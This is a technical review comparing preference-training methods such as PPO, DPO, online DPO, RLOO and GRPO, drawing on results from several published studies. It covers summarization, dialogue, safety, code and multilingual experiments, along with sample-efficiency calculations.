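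On a task of summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia models, online DPO beat offline DPO even though both used the same human preferences. This is puzzling because sampling new summaries and scoring them with a learned reward model adds no information about what people want. To make the comparison fair, the reward model was trained from the same checkpoint and data as the policy, and both versions used the DPO loss and the same settings. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. It won more often in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and a round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

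Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely raised the win rate, so the benefit didn't come simply from more samples. The online round still helped when all the preference data came from one narrow source, which counts against the idea that reward models merely make better use of varied data. The reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward even on held-out pairs of the kind it had trained on, so better performance on unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

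Their proposed answer is that training tends to find simple reward functions first. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for such a reward, while DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO-style training would give the same result if it could restrict its search in this way, but the only practical way they know to do this is to train the reward model first. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports the idea that summaries are easy to judge.

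If the hypothesis is right, online training's advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as generating one. The first test cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing one nearly as simple as judging one. An online round then improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. The second test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a specific human-written summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human-written summary, which could then be copied as the output, so judging is no easier than generating. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

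Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the human-written summary for a new prompt, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

Training on more data could distinguish this explanation from Shi and colleagues' case of a limited policy. Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to vanish once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly, whereas the advantage would persist with any amount of data if the policy can't represent π*. When they trained on different fractions of the summarization data, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy, but a limited policy would also produce a constant advantage.

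## Which method produces better language models in direct comparisons?

No method has won consistently in published experiments. PPO did badly in one 2024 study but beat DPO in two others from the same year. RLOO beat DPO on average in the two studies that compared them, but not in every setting. The results depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned PPO, how they measured quality, and where DPO's preference pairs came from.

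### RLOO, PPO and DPO on the same data

Ahmadian and colleagues compared all three methods on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and on the HH dialogue data. They trained Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and Llama-7B on HH only. Each trained model answered 1,000 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the human-written summaries for TL;DR and with the labellers' chosen responses for HH. The win rates, in percent, were:

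| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

On TL;DR, the win rate of RLOO with k = 4 was 11.3 points higher than DPO's, a gap too large to be chance. On HH with Llama, it was only 2.2 points higher. The standard error of a difference between two such win rates is about 2 points, so the two methods may be equally good there.

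Differences in answer length make the HH result harder to interpret. DPO's answers averaged 104.4 tokens and RLOO's 60.6, so a judge biased towards longer answers would have favoured DPO. For a test prompt about why it hurts to stretch too hard, DPO's answer was five sentences long and included two nearly identical warnings of minor soreness or injury. PPO's entire answer was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury."

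PPO's win rate of 32.0%, with answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, probably reflects the configuration more than PPO in general. The best evidence is the token-level policy gradient in the table, the paper's stripped-down version of PPO, which still trains a critic but had a win rate of 52.3% and answers averaging 39.1 tokens. A few changes to PPO therefore closed about 20 of the 32 points between PPO and RLOO.

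Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this result to PPO's extra components, but it is also evidence that they compared RLOO with a poor version of PPO. They tried two learning rates for PPO and used the lower one, so an even lower rate might have worked better. RLOO still beat the improved version of PPO by 11.8 points, though part of that lead may come from RLOO generating four responses per prompt.

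Xu and colleagues also used HH, with GPT-4 as the judge, but with Llama-2-7B, and PPO did much better. Against the dataset's chosen responses, PPO won 57% of comparisons and lost 22%, while DPO won 55% and lost 24%. In direct comparisons between the two methods, PPO won 42% and DPO won 30%, with 28% ties.

DPO's win rate against the chosen responses was similar in the two studies, at 61.9% and 55%, while PPO's was 32% in the first and 57% in the second. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the base models differ, and the judging instructions and the handling of ties may differ too. But it seems unlikely that a better base model would raise PPO's win rate by 25 points without raising DPO's at all. The most likely explanation is that Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more thoroughly. In their own tests, untuned PPO scored far below its starting model on a coding benchmark.

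PPO also beat iterative DPO, winning 36% of comparisons and losing 28%. A reward model that none of the methods had used in training gave the same order, with average scores of 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO.

### Preference pairs from other models

DPO depends on the responses in its dataset, and Xu and colleagues studied what happens when these differ from what the policy would write. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

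The starting model was Llama-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Some runs began with further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Two evaluation models published with SafeRLHF scored the results. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, the model released by SafeRLHF's creators, and higher is better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses (%) |
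|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5 |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning | 4.47 | 99.6 |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9 |

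When training started from the Alpaca model, DPO made responses only somewhat safer and made them less helpful, while PPO made almost all of them safe and made them more helpful. Extra fine-tuning on safe responses raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute this gain to a closer match between the policy and the preference data, although the fine-tuning may also improve safety by itself.

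Removing pairs of two unsafe responses helped again. On such pairs, DPO trains the policy to prefer one unsafe response over another, which teaches it little about how to answer safely. Also removing pairs of two safe responses, which carry the information about helpfulness, raised safety by 15 points but lowered helpfulness by more than 5.

In their main results, Xu and colleagues compare PPO with a DPO version that scored −2.86 on helpfulness, which makes PPO look far more helpful. Another DPO version scored 2.46, higher than PPO without extra fine-tuning, but a fifth of its responses were unsafe. With extra fine-tuning, PPO was more helpful than every DPO version and within 0.3 points of the highest safety rate, so PPO's lead doesn't depend on which DPO version is used for comparison.

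Iterative DPO, which trains on new responses from the policy, fixed DPO's safety problem on this dataset within two rounds, but its helpfulness score stayed near −3. Xu and colleagues saw the same trade-off with the original Llama 7B, where 100% of iterative DPO's responses were safe, compared with 98.6% of PPO's, but PPO's were clearly more helpful.

A multilingual comparison of RLOO and DPO shows a similar effect. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23 8B, which covers 23 languages. For each prompt, one Cohere model wrote a response in English, which they machine-translated where necessary, and a stronger multilingual model answered in the prompt's language. A reward model then picked the better response.

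DPO trained on these pairs. RLOO, with k = 2, wrote its own responses, and the same reward model scored them. Dang and colleagues searched over learning rates and KL penalties for both methods. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya 23 8B on 200 prompts per language. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Training data | DPO, 23 languages | RLOO, 23 languages | DPO, English | RLOO, English |
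|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 examples | 43.3 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 47.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 examples | 43.8 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 examples | 47.0 | 54.0 | 44.5 | 53.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 examples | 50.2 | 53.4 | 57.5 | 53.0 |

The judge could declare ties, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean the model got worse. Even the lowest average win rate in the table, 43.3%, was higher than the corresponding loss rate, 40.6%.

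RLOO had the higher average for every data mixture. The gap was largest with five languages, at 10.6 points. RLOO also did better on the 18 languages missing from that training data, where it won 54.9% to DPO's 43.3%. With 230,000 examples the gap shrank to 3.2 points, because DPO improved with more data and RLOO didn't. The large RLOO run got worse after half a pass through the data, possibly from over-optimization, so the table shows its best checkpoint.

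The way Dang and colleagues built the pairs may explain part of the gap. The translated response lost 91% of the time, so DPO may have learned mainly to avoid sounding translated, a problem Aya may not have had. RLOO was trained on scores for responses that Aya wrote. In English, where neither response in a pair was a translation, DPO did relatively better and led in two of the four mixtures. Both leads were only 4.5 points, however, which could be chance with 200 prompts.

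The choice of method mattered less when the trained models were compared with competing models. The best RLOO model beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 72.4% of comparisons, and the best DPO model did so in 71.0%.

### Programs scored by tests

The largest gaps between PPO and DPO appear in code generation, where tests replace the reward model. Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems. In PPO training, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

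For iterative DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and the same tests determined which were correct. If none was correct, a solution from the dataset served as the chosen response. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved with at least one of five programs.

| Code Llama size and problem difficulty | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
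| 7B, introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7B, competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13B, introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13B, competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34B, introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B, competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO never improved on supervised fine-tuning. PPO slightly worsened the 7B model but more than doubled the 34B model's score on competition problems. One plausible reason is that PPO can learn from a test-based reward only when some programs pass, and a stronger model writes passing programs more often.

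On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, the comparison used only the 34B model. It wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and after a check against the public tests, ten of them were run on the hidden tests. With supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Iterative DPO solved only 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none.

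The ordinary DPO model was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass through these pairs, it often wrote meaningless fragments of code. Likelihood displacement could explain this. Correct and incorrect programs for the same problem share much of their text, so training that makes the incorrect ones less likely can also make the correct ones less likely, and very few of the programs that gain probability instead will work.

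DPO's score of zero indicates that training collapsed, so it is little evidence of how well DPO could do on code with better pairs or an added fine-tuning loss. The iterative DPO results are more informative because the labels came from the same tests as PPO's rewards. Even nearly perfect labels were not enough to make DPO work in this setup. However, the chosen programs for the hardest problems still came from the dataset, so the policy generated only part of its training data.

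### How much the method matters next to the data

For *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington varied the method, the preference data, the reward model and the prompts separately. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and tested the trained models on 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

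The first experiments applied DPO to 14 public preference datasets. The model's average score was 56.8 after supervised fine-tuning and between 51.5 and 61.0 after DPO, depending on the dataset. The best result came from UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic responses that a language model rated separately on several qualities. Training on it raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, but left factual knowledge almost unchanged.

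Training on 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, gave the worst result, cutting the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. HelpSteer, which has 9,270 pairs and rates different aspects separately, did as well as HH, which has 158,530.

They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 examples. Both methods had the same labelled pairs, and PPO took its training prompts from the same dataset. The average scores were:

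| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO led on all five datasets by a small but statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Replacing Chatbot Arena data with UltraFeedback improved both methods by more than six points.

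The gap between PPO and DPO also varied by skill. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. The safety lead comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. The reasoning lead may reflect a change in style, because PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their steps before answering a mathematics or reasoning problem.

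Using a 70B reward model instead of a 13B one improved PPO only slightly, raising the overall average from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The difference was larger when the researchers tested the reward models directly, by having Tülu 2 write 16 responses per prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. This raised performance by 5.8 points with the 13B reward model and by 10.3 with the 70B one.

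Training the reward model on more data didn't improve the policy. Adding several datasets to UltraFeedback raised the 13B reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether it ranks pairs of responses correctly, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly less than with UltraFeedback alone. Apparently, a reward model can get much better at ranking a fixed set of responses without producing a better policy.

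PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled responses. Using prompts from the grade-school mathematics training set and a large reward model raised accuracy on that benchmark to 62%, from 46% before preference training. The same approach did not help general training, where replacing some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding prompts lowered the average score from 62.8 to 62.4.

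The pattern was similar on the newer Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better on Llama 3, but its results table shows the opposite. Mixed prompts sharply lowered PPO's average, to 58.9.

### Later tests on smaller models

The studies from 2024 each compared only a few methods. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested seventeen, with more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tried three values for each of three settings per method and measured how often the best version beat the starting model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates, in percent, with a 7B Gemma model as judge:

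| Method | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| Online DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as consistently the best methods. Best-of-N here means training the policy to imitate the best of several of its own responses. IPO was not consistently among the best, since it did no better than the starting model on HH.

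The comparison didn't include RLOO, but two closely related methods, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline, both did well. DPO tied with REINFORCE, but it was trained online, so the result doesn't show how DPO performs on fixed preference pairs. PPO trailed the best methods by about 10 points, roughly in line with Ahmadian and colleagues' results. However, the PPO search covered the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature but not λ, so PPO may again have performed below its best.

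The differences among the leaders are too small to rank them. With 200 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 3 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was always better would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO's 75% could be due to chance, or the judge may be more accurate when one response is clearly better. The judge may also share biases with the training reward model, which was another Gemma model. Some runs with high rewards had collapsed into repeated output, including one summary that only repeated the fragment "increa".

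More recent base models don't settle the order. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, mainly studied how training changes a model's internal representations, but also scored the trained models on MT-Bench, with GPT-5.4-mini as judge. They trained three small models on versions of UltraFeedback, using LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average scores out of 10 were:

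| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |

PPO scored best on SmolLM, SimPO on Llama and DPO on Qwen. The gaps between PPO, GRPO and DPO were at most 0.25 points, and each score averages only 80 judged turns, so chance could explain much of the order. All three models were public instruct versions that had already been through post-training, so they perhaps had little left to gain from UltraFeedback. Only odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss, had a large effect, lowering Llama's score to 2.12 and Qwen's to 5.41.

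### Why the studies disagree

PPO has the most settings to get wrong, and its results vary most between studies. Researchers also tend to put more effort into the method they are investigating. RLOO performed best in the study by Ahmadian and colleagues, who set out to show that simpler methods can replace PPO, while PPO performed best when Xu and colleagues investigated what makes it work. Spangher and colleagues gave every method the same amount of compute, which is fairer in one sense but favours methods with few important settings.

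DPO can train on fixed pairs of responses or on new responses from the policy itself. It did worst on fixed pairs that other models or people had written, as in SafeRLHF, CodeContests and the multilingual experiment. When it trained on the policy's new responses, it tied with REINFORCE in Spangher and colleagues' tests and came close to PPO on HH. Online DPO also beat offline DPO in Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments. Outside code, training on new responses therefore probably matters more than the choice between DPO's loss and a policy gradient.

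The size of the gap depends on the test. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points across all 11 benchmarks but 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares chat answers. Preference training barely changes factual knowledge, so including factual tests in the average shrinks the gap. A judge model's bias toward certain lengths or styles can widen the gap on chat tests. Studies that report only win rates will therefore tend to find larger gaps.

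None of these experiments trained models to write long chains of reasoning. RLOO's lead over PPO was measured on short answers. On long mathematical solutions, PPO-style training with a repaired critic usually beat GRPO. For short answers scored by a reward model, RLOO is probably a better choice than PPO, unless the developer is willing to tune PPO carefully.

| Study | Models | Task and measure | Main result | Main weakness |
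|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) | Pythia-6.9B, Llama-7B | Summaries and dialogue, GPT-4 | RLOO beat PPO and DPO | PPO poorly configured |
| Xu and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2-7B | Dialogue, GPT-4 | PPO preferred to DPO, 42% to 30% | Close to a tie against the dataset's responses |
| Xu and colleagues (2024) | Llama 7B, Llama-2-7B | Safety and helpfulness, evaluation models | PPO had the best combination of the two | DPO depended heavily on which pairs they kept |
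| Xu and colleagues (2024) | Code Llama 7B to 34B | Programming, hidden tests | PPO well ahead at 34B | Ordinary DPO collapsed |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) | Tülu 2 13B, Llama 3 8B | 11 benchmarks | PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average at 13B | RLOO not tested |
| Dang and colleagues (2024) | Aya 23 8B | Open-ended prompts in 23 languages, GPT-4-Turbo | RLOO ahead of DPO by 3 to 11 points | DPO's pairs came from other models |
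| Spangher and colleagues (2025) | Gemma 2B | Summaries and dialogue, Gemma 7B | GRPO, REINFORCE and online DPO ahead of PPO | Judge about 70% accurate |
| Sinha and colleagues (2026) | Three models of 3B to 4B | MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini | Order changed with the base model | Small gaps, 80 judged turns |

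## How well does each method use labels and generated responses?

Sample efficiency can mean the quality a method reaches per human label or per response generated during training. Labelling takes people's time, while generating responses takes computation. The TL;DR dataset has about 93,000 labelled pairs, while Huang and colleagues' PPO runs on the same task generated a million summaries. Offline DPO is very efficient by the second measure because it generates no responses during training. PPO and RLOO usually learn more from each label, but they do so by generating far more text.

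### Getting more from a fixed set of labels

Once a reward model is trained, PPO and RLOO can keep generating new responses and scoring them with it, even for unlabelled prompts. Using unlabelled prompts helped with grade-school mathematics in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. The new scores are based only on what the reward model learned from the labels, so they get less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the labelled ones.

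DPO can only reuse its existing pairs, which eventually leads to overfitting. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on TL;DR. Offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. At 128 pairs per step, that is nearly five passes through the dataset, if they used all of it. Shi and colleagues' bound on sample requirements also favours reward models, at least when the reward is sparse.

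Guo and colleagues' alternative was online DPO without a reward model. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, picked the better one. They did the same with IPO and with SLiC, a loss that stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is large enough. Human raters then compared each online model with its offline version:

| Loss and task | Online better (%) | Tie (%) | Offline better (%) |
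|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, TL;DR | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |
| IPO, TL;DR | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| SLiC, TL;DR | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 |

These large gaps may not come from fresh responses alone, because the offline runs used human labels while the online runs used many more labels from PaLM 2-L. Online DPO overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps, by which point PaLM 2-L had compared 512,000 pairs. Human labels for those pairs would have cost about $2.6 million at the roughly $5 per comparison that Mikhailov and colleagues paid. Online DPO therefore uses labels very inefficiently if a person has to judge every pair.

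One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to choose which pairs to label. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) tested this on TL;DR with simulated labels, and its selection method reached a given win rate with fewer labels than two rival methods. Another way is to use the best judge on only a few responses. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research experiments. A second copy of Haiku scores the plans, guided by written feedback from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The paper measures efficiency by the number of Opus judgements needed for training.

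### The same labels with different responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the source of the responses from the source of the labels in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of human labellers. Both the offline and online runs trained a policy with the IPO loss. The offline runs trained it directly on the golden model's labels, while the online runs used those labels to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled new responses from the policy.

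Online training did better on all four datasets. It reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning doesn't explain the result. They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
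| Online training covers more varied responses | Train offline on the online run's pairs, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are poor at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on labelled pairs with its win rate | No clear relationship |
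| Pairwise losses cause the gap | Imitate only the better response in each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. In their original order, the saved pairs reproduce the online run, because the policy starts from the same point and trains on the same batches. Shuffling the pairs removed most of the advantage, even though it changed only their order. This is probably because the policy learns most from pairs that compare responses it might currently write, so pairs from late in the online run are of little use early in training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the policy.

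Coverage probably still matters. When the loss only trained the policy to imitate the better response, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the difference in performance between the two also shrank on two of three tasks.

In the accuracy test, a policy's own accuracy didn't predict its win rate. But the separate preference model was more accurate than the policies, and its better labels may be part of the online advantage. That would fit Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is easier to learn than generating.

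Tang and colleagues also found that offline training worked better on pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model than on pairs in which both came from later, stronger policies. Developers who plan to use offline DPO should therefore generate the pairs with the model they are about to train, even if a better model is available.

### When fresh responses help

Fresh responses help most when the best responses are ones the starting model rarely writes. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, showed this with three artificial tasks in which only the length of a response mattered:

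- In Min Length, shorter was always better, so the best responses were unlike the model's usual ones.
- In Mode Length, the best length was the average length in the data, which the model already produced often.
- In Skew Length, shorter was better again, but most of the labelled responses were also much shorter than the model's own.

They trained with PPO and varied how many responses the policy generated at a time, from 64 to 256, using 64 in each gradient step. With 256, PPO updates the policy three times before it uses the last 64 responses. Smaller batches, whose responses came from a more recent policy, sped up progress on Min Length, helped even more on Skew Length, and made almost no difference on Mode Length.

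Real preference data often resembles the harder cases, because labellers tend to prefer longer answers than the model usually writes. In a more realistic test with Pythia-1.4B and general instructions, more recently generated responses again led to higher rewards, this time with REINFORCE.

Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO online, using fresh responses labelled by a reward model. Online DPO learned faster than PPO and offline DPO and ended with better policies on Min Length and Skew Length, while all the methods did about equally well on Mode Length. Tajwar and colleagues don't claim that online DPO always beats PPO, and tasks based only on length can't establish that.

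### How much of the gap online DPO closes

In an experiment at Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested this on ordinary tasks (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated the responses. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses. The same reward model or answer checker labelled the responses in every run, which avoids the main problem with Guo and colleagues' comparison.

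They also trained with GRPO, taking one gradient step per batch and, as in Dr. GRPO, not dividing by response length or by the standard deviation of rewards. Except for how it applies the KL penalty, this version matches RLOO up to a constant factor, so the results are useful evidence about RLOO too.

On Math500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 47.4% before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. Updating the generating copy every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%, and fully online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58% and 59%. DPO therefore needed only occasional updates to close the gap. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard:

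| Method | Update of the generating copy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard, where it closed about three quarters of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO. Updating every 10 steps closed only about 30% of that gap. Offline DPO was far behind both online methods on both benchmarks. Spangher and colleagues found that online DPO and REINFORCE tied, which fits this pattern. Xu and colleagues' coding experiments don't fit it, because iterative DPO did badly there, but some of its chosen programs came from the dataset.

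The mathematics gives a reason to expect similar results from online DPO and RLOO. Suppose two responses have a score gap Δr and an implicit reward gap Δr̂, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average online DPO update is then

β[σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂)] [∇log π(y_1|x) − ∇log π(y_2|x)]

For small gaps, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, so the weight is about (β/4)(Δr − Δr̂). RLOO with two responses has a weight of ½(Δr − Δr̂), which differs only by a constant factor, and adjusting the learning rate can offset that.

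The RLOO and DPO weights are no longer similar when the score gap is large. At the start of training, when Δr̂ is zero, raising the gap from 2 to 8 makes RLOO's weight four times as large but raises DPO's only from 0.38β to 0.50β. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for a special way of sampling the pairs, and their error term also grows with the size of the rewards. Online DPO usually marks the higher-scoring response as chosen every time, so the two methods match less closely than the formula suggests.

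### Using all the responses or only the best

RLOO learns from every response it generates. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) also generates k responses per prompt, but it fine-tunes the policy on the best one and discards the rest. If four responses score 2, 1, 0 and 1, RAFT makes the first more likely, while RLOO also makes the third less likely. RAFT also fine-tunes on the best response regardless of how good it is, even if all four are bad.

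Ahmadian and colleagues compared the two methods with the same models and data as in their PPO experiments. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 61.3 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 59.5 |

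RLOO with two responses per prompt beat RAFT with four on two of the three tests. Only the 5.5-point lead on HH with Pythia is clearly larger than chance would explain, but even a tie would mean RLOO needed half as many responses to match RAFT. Doubling the number of responses per prompt added 3.4 points to RAFT's average and only 0.6 to RLOO's.

RAFT was also more sensitive than RLOO to errors in the reward. When Ahmadian and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. Noise can change which response ranks first, and RAFT then trains on the wrong one. RLOO's update depends on all the scores, so a single error affects it less.

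Online DPO is somewhere between the two. If the policy generates more than two responses per prompt, DPO typically pairs the best with the worst and ignores the others. With a pass/fail reward, it must also skip any prompt whose responses all pass or all fail. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, this excluded about half the mathematics prompts. Such prompts also provide no learning signal for RLOO and GRPO.

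### How many responses per prompt?

A larger k gives RLOO a better baseline, but with a fixed number of responses per batch, it leaves fewer prompts in each batch. A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Let N be the number of responses in a batch, which then has N/k prompts. Let v be the variance that one response would add to the gradient estimate with a perfect baseline, and let u be the variance of the true gradient across prompts.

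Averaging k responses divides v by k, and the noisy leave-one-out baseline multiplies it by k/(k − 1). That leaves v/(k − 1) per prompt. Averaging over N/k prompts then gives a total variance of

(k/N) [u + v/(k − 1)]

With N = 64, v = 9 and u = 1, the result is:

| k | Prompts | Noise from responses | Noise from prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
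| 8 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Going from two to four responses per prompt cuts the noise from responses by a third, but going from eight to sixteen barely changes it. The best number is k = 1 + √(v/u), which is 4 here. Larger groups make sense when responses to the same prompt vary a lot or when different prompts lead to similar policy updates. They also make sense when good prompts are scarce, since the budget can't go to new ones.

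With pass/fail rewards, sampling larger groups of responses per prompt wastes fewer responses but doesn't give the policy more prompts to learn from. Small groups often contain only failures. If the policy succeeds one time in eight, only 22% of pairs contain both a success and a failure, compared with 66% of groups of eight. But 64 responses make 32 pairs and only eight groups of eight, so the batch has about seven useful prompts with pairs and about five with the larger groups.

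### Reusing old responses

A method that can train on the same responses many times needs to generate fewer of them. DPO can do this most easily, because its loss compares two given responses and doesn't depend on which model generated them. The policy gradient, however, is an average over the current policy's responses, and averaging over an older policy's responses generally gives a different result.

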